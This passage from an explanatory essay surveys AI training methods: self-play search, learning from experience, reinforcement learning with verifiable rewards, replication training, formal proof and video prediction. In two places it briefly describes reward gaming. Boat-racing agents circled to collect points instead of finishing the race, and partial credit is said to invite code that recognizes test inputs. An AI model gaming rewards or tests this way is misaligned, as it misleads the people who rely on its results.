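where Q is the average result of the lines that have already gone through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how adventurous the search is. The second term is large for moves that the network favors but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as n grows, so results gradually outweigh first impressions. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner, and that estimate updates Q for every move on the way there.

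Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins the queen six moves later and spends 60% of its visits on that move. Training then adjusts the network to give the sacrifice a probability of about 60% and to predict the player who won the game. The next search starts with better guesses and looks further along the promising lines, so it produces better targets for the next round of training.

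This also gets around the sparse feedback from wins and losses, because the search gives the network a target at every move, as text does at every token. The extra targets come from computation and the game's rules rather than from people. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the games, and overtook Stockfish after about four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

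AlphaZero's search needs an exact simulator, though, to give the position after each move and to determine when somebody has won. DeepMind's later MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves well enough to plan in Go and Atari games, but those are also closed environments with a score. Transformer notes that what such a system learns about chess wouldn't automatically carry over to Othello or protein folding, even if its learning method would.

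### The Era of Experience

The best-known case for going further in this direction is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. In their view, an agent's own experience stays useful as the agent improves, because a better agent gets into situations that a weaker one would never reach.

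Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn continuously for months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly starts afresh with each conversation. These agents would act through computers, instruments and robots, and might reason in ways that don't resemble human language. Their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. If an expert rated its advice instead, the assistant would earn no reward for discovering a better treatment that the expert didn't recognize. They add that an agent trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

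But a measurable quantity can be a bad goal. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents earned points by hitting targets along a boat-racing course. The agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second network to combine many measurements into a reward and change the combination when users are unhappy. This would help where users can see that something is wrong.

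Silver and Sutton also concede that agents like AlphaZero never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, which is why most of the field moved to language models. No system trained on experience alone has done so since. Their main example of the new era, the theorem prover AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people.

Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, the largest seed round in European history, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Its goal is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, summarize the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation."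 In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that three of the new hires had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which did begin by imitating people. Ineffable has no product yet, so for now the funding reflects what investors expect and is little evidence of whether the method works.

### Sutton's case against language models

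Sutton's objections to language models would remain even with unlimited text. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that a model of the world predicts what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. He also said that a language model has no goal. In chess, a move is good if it helps you win, so a player can test advice by following it. A text predictor has no such test, and Sutton argued that without one it can't have knowledge. Finally, its weights stop changing after training, so it may react to something unexpected within a conversation but learns nothing permanent from it.

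The experiments with small worlds count against the first objection, at least as a general claim. Othello-GPT and the taxi model trained on random walks both learned good maps of their worlds from sequences alone. But those sequences recorded actual moves and turns, while most web text records what people chose to say about events, so Sutton could accept both results and still object to web text.

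Patel answered the second objection by arguing that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, after which reinforcement learning can supply the goal. By then, language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

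They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that nobody shows a baby which muscles to move, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thought that fully understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error.

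The gap between squirrels and people may be small biologically, but the goal is general capability, and no squirrel does any of the intellectual work that requires. A machine that could learn as well as a squirrel would be a great achievement, but it would still need what people have written down, or a lot of time to rediscover it. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix*, the best-known reply of this kind comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, unlike animals, which develop through experience, and he thinks refining these models is a legitimate path.

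Sutton has also started his own company, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, explained the move in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton put language at "20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence and called synthetic data a big mistake. His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Any program that generates data therefore describes a much smaller world. When the interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built those simulators and kept correcting them. He said agents should build their own simulators from experience.

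The big world hypothesis is also a problem for Ineffable. Huang and Lin say that its agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulator. If Sutton is right, that world will be too small. The real world is big enough, but it supplies experience slowly. Silver and Sutton point out that a drug trial can't be completed overnight, and they think such delays could slow AI progress. Learning from experience alone could meet the difficulty condition in a rich enough world. But the data condition requires a world that is broad and supplies experience quickly, and so far the worlds that supply it quickly have been narrow.

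Sutton and Javed are less strict about pretraining than Ineffable's investors. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. The obstacle to continued learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a network on one new example damages what it already knows. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposed design, which gives every weight its own learning rate and has the system learn those rates. Most weights would then hardly change when a new example arrives. Javed thinks the same algorithms could train a new language model from the start. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that the model itself may not have to learn continually if the larger system around it does.

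### One training step

Training a language model with reinforcement learning requires a way to check its answers, rather than a world for it to act in. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard setup, which uses a collection of questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program then gives it a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward, and *Agentic Large Language Models* presents it as an improvement on earlier training that relied on human feedback.

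For example, the model might be asked how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 46. The model makes 16 attempts. Four end in 46, and most of the others end in 52 because the model counted the 6 shared numbers twice.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43, so every correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and every wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes all the tokens in the correct attempts more likely, in proportion to 1.73, and all the tokens in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0.58.

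Nobody tells the model which step made the difference. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show how the comparison can find it anyway. For any feature of an attempt, the push is proportional to

(share of correct attempts with the feature) − (share of wrong attempts with it).

Suppose all four correct attempts subtract the shared numbers, and so do three of the twelve wrong ones, which make mistakes elsewhere. The difference between the two fractions is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so subtracting becomes more likely. If every attempt opens with the same phrase, the difference is zero and the phrase becomes neither more nor less likely. A single group gives a noisy estimate, and a correct attempt can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm. Over many groups, though, the steps that tend to lead to correct answers become more likely.

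### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The most influential demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Its report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also described R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with this kind of reward directly after pretraining, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The reward depended only on the answer and the format.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which accounts for the 5.3 million attempts in Thinking Machines' estimate. On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When it answered each question 64 times and submitted the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for R1 itself DeepSeek first trained the model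 on some readable examples.

R1-Zero's starting score matters as much as its final one. Its base model had 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. Before any reinforcement learning, that model could solve about one in six problems from a competition that most people would fail completely.

### Why the model has to succeed sometimes

If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the questions the model most needs to learn from. Making more attempts helps only within limits. If the success rate is p, the chance of at least one reward in 1,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is close to zero when p is far below 1 in 1,000.

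| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt, 99.9% of batches of 1,000 attempts contain no success. The model needs a million attempts on average to earn one reward, which is 10 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt.

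An untrained network would do far worse. Suppose the reward requires only five particular tokens in a row, for the box and the number inside it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random output has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of producing them at any given point. AlphaZero didn't face this problem, because almost every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random. Few tasks outside games produce a winner however badly everyone performs.

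Training on easier problems first can help a model that rarely solves harder ones. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. It solves a five-step problem of the same kind 3% of the time, so it earns about 30 rewards in 1,000 attempts. If practice on short problems makes each step 95% reliable, the model will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time, although it has never been rewarded for solving one.

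### Does the training add ability?

The same calculation helps with a dispute that has gone on since 2025. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two views, one that training with verifiable rewards only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and the other that it creates new ones. The paper supports the second view, arguing that training on solvable sub-tasks can produce long chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. In the example, the model got better at steps it could already do, and so gained an ability that no realistic number of attempts would have revealed before.

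Most of the evidence for the skeptical side uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest, the second is far better on a single attempt. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the first solves 92% of them and the second still solves 60%.

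Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they started from solved more problems when allowed hundreds of attempts. On two mathematics tests, with up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1% of the problems were solved only after the training. The training seemed to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while losing some solutions they had found only rarely.

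When k is very large, a model can also score well by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone making 1,024 random guesses at each problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions and found valid reasoning, but the large-k scores are still a generous measure of what a model can do.

Researchers at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025), which reported that much longer training on a wider range of tasks let a small model solve some problems that its starting model failed on even with extensive sampling. But Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) suggests that part of such gains may come from models finishing their answers within the token limit more often. Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Under limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from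 whether the model finished its answer. For a later version of ProRL, tested at the limit it had trained under, this accounted for the entire gain on physics problems.

When given enough room to finish their answers, most of the trained models improved by more often solving problems that the starting model could already solve some of the time. They rarely solved a problem that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, and such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five of them (3.5%) held up on further testing. All of these models had already learned to reason at length before this training, so they may have had less to gain than a model that had only been pretrained.

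In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with a raw model with 4 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to raise its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the raw model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the raw model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain.

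The "Alright" result is strong evidence that some of the ability was already there, since one word can't teach mathematics. The 4% result is weaker evidence than it looks. An average chess player who received a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would win many more games, but that wouldn't show the player already knew those moves. When Zhang and colleagues used the untrained model's first choice at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's choices. A large part of what training added was therefore knowing what to choose at those decisive positions.

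*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests that what a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on how long it is trained. After a short run, the model got 29 grade-school problems right that it had previously got wrong, but the original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from formatting answers properly. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

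The best evidence that training can build something new comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who used a small artificial world so they could check every step. Its rules replace short strings with single letters; for example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They trained a Transformer from scratch on single replacements, then rewarded it for reducing long strings to the right letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit.

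At first the model only got better at single steps. Later it began to combine them, turning "bae" directly into "a", and by about 12,500 rounds of training these shortcuts outnumbered single steps. Before the training, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterward, it reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. Training the model to copy only its own successful attempts worked faster at first but then leveled off, because those attempts also contained invalid shortcuts, which the model learned. The main result also held for a pretrained language model that simplified logic circuits.

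As with ProRL, the token limit complicates this result, because the original model might have solved many of the hard problems one step at a time if allowed to write more. But the shortcuts were new and valid. The model had also started with reliable single steps, and 60% of its practice problems were short enough to solve with those alone.

So reinforcement learning can assemble familiar steps into procedures that the original model would almost never have produced, but none of these experiments shows it supplying knowledge the model lacks. Yang tried to teach a model such knowledge by describing, in five ways, the physical setup of problems it almost never solved, and found no clear benefit on new problems beyond ordinary training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes a more optimistic case for small hints from a stronger teacher, which can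 turn a hopeless problem into one the model sometimes solves, though part of the new ability then comes from the teacher.

### What more computation buys

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), usually called the ScaleRL study, is the closest counterpart to the scaling laws for pretraining. It used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time and found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve in the computation C:

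R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C½/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C½ is the computation needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C½ achieves 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times achieves 99%. The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the rest well. Many popular refinements of the method changed how fast a model approached its ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling itself, which was higher for a larger pretrained model.

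Any success rate has a ceiling, since it cannot go above 100%. Once a model has learned what it can from one set of problems, a developer can train it on harder ones and start a new curve of success rates. The supply of suitable problems therefore matters more than it would if a model could keep learning from a fixed set forever.

Toby Ord is more pessimistic about how much computation reinforcement learning needs. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he read OpenAI's published graphs for its first reasoning models and found that raising AIME scores from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times more computation while the model answered, or 10,000 times more during reinforcement learning. He estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation.

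Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total compute because developers started from so little. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both use 100, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* draws the same conclusion but says the total grows about tenfold in the second case, when it grows 5.5 times. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning from that point would multiply the total by about 50. xAI indicated that Grok 4, in 2025, used roughly equal amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

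Progress didn't slow down after that, as Epoch AI's and Todd's reports show. One reason may be that Ord's estimate is for a fixed method, while developers kept finding better methods and better problems. His graphs also show performance on a competition with a fixed set of questions, where gaining the last few points always takes a lot of compute. The argument about cost still applies to anyone who wants to make reinforcement learning the main training task just by doing more of it.

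### Rebuilding existing software

The company Mechanize proposes much more reinforcement learning, in far more varied environments. Its founders are Matthew Barnett, who devised the Direct Approach, and Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla law. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they compare reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers trained a separate narrow system for each job. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person six years of continuous work at five minutes each. They want to increase the amount of training work to about 10,000 years, measured the same way.

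To find so much work, they suggest replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program, along with access to the program itself, and must write a new version that behaves identically. A computer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. The model would start by copying small command-line tools, then move on to websites, professional software and games.

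Rebuilding a large program takes careful reading, planning over weeks, and the patience to find out why two outputs differ in one place. AI agents are often weak at these skills, which are useful far beyond programming. However, the task leaves out much of what programmers and other people do at work, because someone has already decided what to build and described it precisely, and the requirements don't change partway through. An AI that could replicate programs perfectly would be a superb engineer but might still have poor judgment about what is worth making, so the task alone does not meet the difficulty condition.

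The internet has a huge amount of software, and each program can be used to grade attempts to recreate it. But the best-documented programs are open source, and a pretrained model has probably read their code, so it could earn the reward by remembering it. New kinds of software may also run out before software itself does. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 years of work would be 200,000 projects of 100 hours each, and a model would probably learn little from the ten-thousandth file converter that it hadn't learned from the first hundred. GameSmith's models similarly benefited more from new kinds of games than from more matches.

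Success is also rare on long projects. Almost no early attempt at a whole spreadsheet program would match the original, so the reward has to count how many tests the copy passes, and the tasks have to get harder gradually. Partial credit encourages shortcuts, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs. Mechanize acknowledges that good tests take effort to write. The plan seems workable for a model that can already program, but it doesn't help a network that can't read the specification.

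### Formal mathematics

The reward is most trustworthy in formal mathematics. Languages such as Lean state every definition and proof step precisely enough for a small program to check. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, so a persuasive but wrong argument gets no reward.

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed this as a route to general AI in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He regarded mathematical reasoning as reasoning in general, since it covers tasks like checking that a program is correct and working out what a physical theory implies. People have formalized only a small part of mathematics, so Szegedy wanted a system that would translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements and then try to prove them. As the system got better at proving, it would be better able to check its translations,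 and improved translation would then give it harder statements to prove.

DeepMind's AlphaProof carried out much of this plan. It combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm, using proof steps in place of moves and Lean in place of the rules of chess. Another language model translated about a million problems into formal statements, often in several versions. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof first trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem at first, it trained on easier variations until it could solve the original, which took up to three days.

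The data condition looks easy to meet here because a program can generate true statements endlessly, but nearly all of them are uninteresting. AlphaProof relied on people to pose problems worth proving. On scaling, frontier models have since gone well beyond Olympiad problems, producing machine-checked proofs of new results.

Whether formal mathematics meets the difficulty condition depends on how much of Szegedy's plan we include. A system that only proves formal statements could become superhuman at it without learning everyday facts, such as what a hospital is. Reading mathematical writing and working out what its author meant requires far more knowledge of language and people, but a system would learn to do that largely by predicting text.

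Yang's comparison gives a rough idea of how far mathematical training carries over. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and nearly all of those that disclosed their data had seen almost no physics. Where the starting model had enough room to finish, training raised reliability on physics problems by about three percentage points, compared with about eight on competition mathematics by a slightly different measure. Before training, the same families of models were right on 85% to 91% of the standard mathematics problems they finished, but on only 21% to 56% of the physics ones. Solving a physics problem begins with deciding which principle applies and which effects are small enough to ignore. Lean can check everything that follows from that decision, but not whether the decision fits the world.

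## Predicting video

Predicting video is the alternative training task most like predicting text. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, pointed out that the internet has plenty of both, that a model can learn from either without labels, and that video contains physical information that is hard to put into words. A clip of someone filling a glass shows how water moves, how glass bends light and what happens when the water reaches the rim. But video models were still used mostly to make entertainment, while language models had already affected the world in major ways.

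Most current video models learn by removing noise. Engineers usually compress each clip into a smaller grid of numbers, mix those numbers with random noise, and train the model to estimate the noise. The loss is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(noisy clip, t, c)‖²,

where ε is the noise, ε̂ is the model's estimate, t is the noise level, and c is any extra information the model gets, such as the first frame or a caption. Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8 and the noise for it is −0.4. A mixture of 70% clip and 30% noise gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.44. The model can't recover −0.4 from 0.44 alone, but neighboring points and successive frames usually look alike, so the rest of the clip helps. When there is little noise, the model can mostly rely on nearby points. When there is almost nothing but noise, it needs to know what scenes look like and how they tend to develop.

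To make a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. If the first frame stays fixed, the result is a prediction of what happens next.

The supply of video is large. On a page from the venture capital firm a16z, Midha and Song (2024) estimated that the start-up Luma trained one video model on the equivalent of hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is about as much as the whole effective stock of text. Song was Luma's chief scientist, so the estimate isn't neutral, and a model may learn much less from a token of video than from a token of text.

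One second of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second contains 66 million color values, while a narrator says two or three words in that time. Most of those values are nearly the same as in the frame before. A ball 40 pixels wide covers 0.14% of the picture, so a model that puts the ball in completely the wrong place gets less than 0.3% of the picture wrong. The model may reduce its error more by predicting the leaves in the background. This is a more severe form of the problem of commas and murderers, and one reason LeCun wants models to predict something other than pixels.

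### Why language models succeeded first

In June 2025, Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, asked in his newsletter *Learning and Control* why language models had succeeded where video models had failed. In passages that latentnumber (2025) quoted from the essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, he first describes a hopeful view. Physicists accept Hooke's law as the right account of a spring because it is simple and predicts well. Next-token prediction is also simple, and it reproduces many functions of the human mind, so perhaps the mind learns in a similar way. If so, we might expect a model that learned from video to form ideas about the physical world much as people do.

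Levine suggests instead that language models copy what people have already learned, through "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People learned from experience that cups break and that strangers may lie, and they took this knowledge for granted when they wrote billions of sentences. A model that predicts those sentences can pick up the ideas without repeating the experience. A video model has to form the ideas itself, and nobody knows what algorithm people use to do that.

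He gave a more concrete version in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, using the example of a camera pointing out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could improve its predictions by learning how people behave in crowds, but also by learning about the ice particles in the clouds. A person could study the scene for decades without getting to the pedestrians. In text, people have already selected the parts that matter to them.

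This is mainly an argument about the scaling condition. Levine doesn't deny that a perfect predictor of the view from the window would have to understand the pedestrians. But he argues that a model can reduce its loss a great deal while learning very little that we care about.

The best reply is that people choose what to film, unlike the view from a window, and they often film someone repairing a bicycle, explaining a proof or arguing with a politician. Much of the selection that Levine attributes to writing has therefore happened before the camera starts. Many recordings also contain language. A model that perfectly predicted a filmed lecture with sound would have to predict the lecturer's next words, so it would need everything that a perfect predictor of the transcript needs. If predicting text meets the difficulty condition, predicting video with sound does too. But the words are a tiny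 part of the signal, so the reply does little to weaken Levine's argument about how much computation predicting video takes.

Researchers at Meta and New York University use Plato's cave to make the opposite point. In the allegory, prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the real world. According to The Decoder, the researchers think language models have learned to describe the shadows without seeing the objects that cast them. They call text a lossy compression of reality. Both sides may be right, since text leaves out most of what a camera records but keeps what people thought worth mentioning.

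Levine also suggested a remedy: give the learner a purpose. Someone who knows they will have to play tennis after a year of watching sports can watch for the right things, while someone who finds out only at the end has wasted most of the year. He expects robots to learn more from video for this reason, though he doesn't think having a purpose solves the whole problem.

### Veo 3

Levine told Patel that video models had not yet developed an understanding of the world that people could use for anything besides making more images and videos. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (September 2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented evidence that this was changing. They gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video that began with the image. Many vision problems fit this format. For example, to test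 whether the model could pick out the objects in a photograph, they asked for a video in which each object turned a different flat color and the background faded to green.

"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" analyzes 18,384 videos from Google DeepMind's Veo 3. The researchers generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks, ranging from sharpening blurred photographs to rolling a burrito, and judged the results themselves. They took even one success in 12 as a sign that the model had the ability. This standard is lenient, but removing noise was the only one of these tasks that resembled the model's training.

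Nearly all the videos came from seven other tasks, which the researchers measured more carefully. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialized system. It separated objects about as well as Nano Banana, Google's image editor. With ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, it solved 78% of them. Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3, solved 14%.

Allowing ten attempts raises the score a lot. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 14% of single attempts would solve 78% of the mazes within ten. Small changes in the instructions also mattered. In completing symmetrical patterns, the best wording scored 40 percentage points higher than the worst on familiar shapes and 64 points higher on random patterns. Veo 3 could complete visual analogies that involved changing an object's color or size, but did worse than random guessing on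 reflections and rotations.

A language model may have done some of this work. Google's service uses one to rewrite every request before the video model receives it, so the rewriter could solve a puzzle and describe the answer in the rewritten request. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with Sudoku. As a check, they gave the input images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model that can read images. It couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task by itself.

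This check makes it unlikely that the rewriter solved those three tasks alone. It doesn't cover most of the other tasks, and the rewriter could still have helped by turning a vague request into a precise description of what the video should show. Gemini was better than Veo 3 at small mazes when it received them as text. Veo 3 did better on 9×9 mazes, which is some evidence that drawing the route helps.

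Wiedemer and colleagues call this drawing process a "chain of frames", by analogy with language models that reason in writing before they answer. The analogy may be loose, because a language model's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Many video models instead remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so the end of a route can influence its beginning.

### Where the models fail

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025). Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and reading charts. They generated six videos per problem with each of six models, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the videos from 0 to 4.

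Every model averaged below 2. OpenAI's Sora 2 did best with 1.72, and Veo 3 scored 1.45. Most models scored around 2 on visual stability, but none scored above 0.6 for following the steps in the instructions.

The researchers also looked at Veo 3's videos in detail. It could follow a short path with few branches, but almost always failed on long routes with many. When asked to connect points in a figure, it often drew something symmetrical instead of the requested lines. When it had to manipulate a cucumber, it made a new one appear. It often altered the numbers and bars in charts while zooming in on them. Guo and colleagues concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" at reasoning on their own, though they might be useful alongside models built for reasoning.

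The scores are weak evidence because no category has more than seven problems, the grader is another AI model, and several of its criteria assess the video's quality rather than whether the answer is right. The detailed failures are more informative, and they fit Wiedemer and colleagues' results fairly well. A model that makes a few correct moves in some attempts will do well on small mazes with ten tries and badly on long problems.

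### Learning from examples

In November 2026, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Video models are in-context learners* that video models can learn from examples in their input, as GPT-3 did. They tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 without changing either model's weights.

They wanted a task that the models were very unlikely to have seen, so they invented a way of scrambling colors. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the new values are

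- red = 255 − old blue,
- green = old green,
- blue = old red + 128, minus 256 if the sum is above 255.

A grass-green pixel (60, 140, 50) becomes pink (205, 140, 188). The models received an image, a written description of the rule, and zero to ten examples of other images before and after scrambling. The description didn't change with the number of examples, so any improvement had to come from the examples.

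Given only the description, Omni 1.1 produced output about as far from the correct image as the original was. The researchers then tried 32 formats, which differed in how the examples were arranged and in whether the model edited a video, extended it, filled in a blank area or made a new one. A single example reduced the error in 31 of them. In 28 formats, four examples did better than one. That number fell to 20 when the task was to recolor a moving video instead of a still image.

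Much of the gain from the first example probably comes from matching a style, not from working out the rule. An example that showed only a scrambled image, without the original, helped almost as much as a complete pair. Such an image shows what kind of colors the result should have, but not which old color produces which new one. The gains from later examples are better evidence that the model learned the rule, although Hochlehnert and colleagues say that improvement with more examples can't by itself show which explanation is right.

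Examples also helped with several standard vision tasks. When the models tracked objects through a video, one labeled frame cut Omni 1.1's error from 83% to 62% and Seedance 2.5's from 84% to 51%. The error for specialized systems is about 10%.

The gains on reasoning tasks were smaller and less consistent. On a set of 50 visual puzzles, five examples reduced the error so slightly that the change could have been chance. When the task was to show which of three containers a falling ball would land in, two or three examples helped most, and more made the results worse. On cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules, Seedance 2.5's error also fell with the first example and then rose again.

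One reason for these reversals is that the models mixed up the examples and combined parts of different scenes. Another is that, for the mazes and the falling ball, the examples and the question shared one frame, so with five examples the question got only a sixth of the space. A correct answer didn't always mean that the model had understood the physics. In one video, Omni 1.1 put the ball in the right container but moved it at quite the wrong speed.

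### How much comes from language?

Hochlehnert and colleagues ask whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples in the same way, and leave the question open. Both of their models accept text as well as images and video, and need language to interpret a request such as "here is an example with its solution". Veo 3 also takes written instructions. We can't learn from these systems what training on a very large collection of video with no captions or transcripts would produce.

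The color scramble is some evidence that Omni 1.1's abilities don't come entirely from language. The model had the complete rule in words but couldn't apply it until it saw an example. Whatever it knew about subtracting from 255 helped little when it had to produce an image.

In another test, Hochlehnert and colleagues gave a small open model, Wan 2.1, the end of a video clip and no text. They then measured how well it could remove noise from three possible continuations, which showed the same event from three camera positions. The error was lowest for the continuation from the correct camera in 197 of 198 cases. The model clearly used the earlier frames, but this is an easy test of understanding. Consecutive frames from one camera look almost identical, so a program that only compared pixels might do as well. The model's training also involved language, because it had learned to make videos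 from written descriptions.

### A video model against a language model

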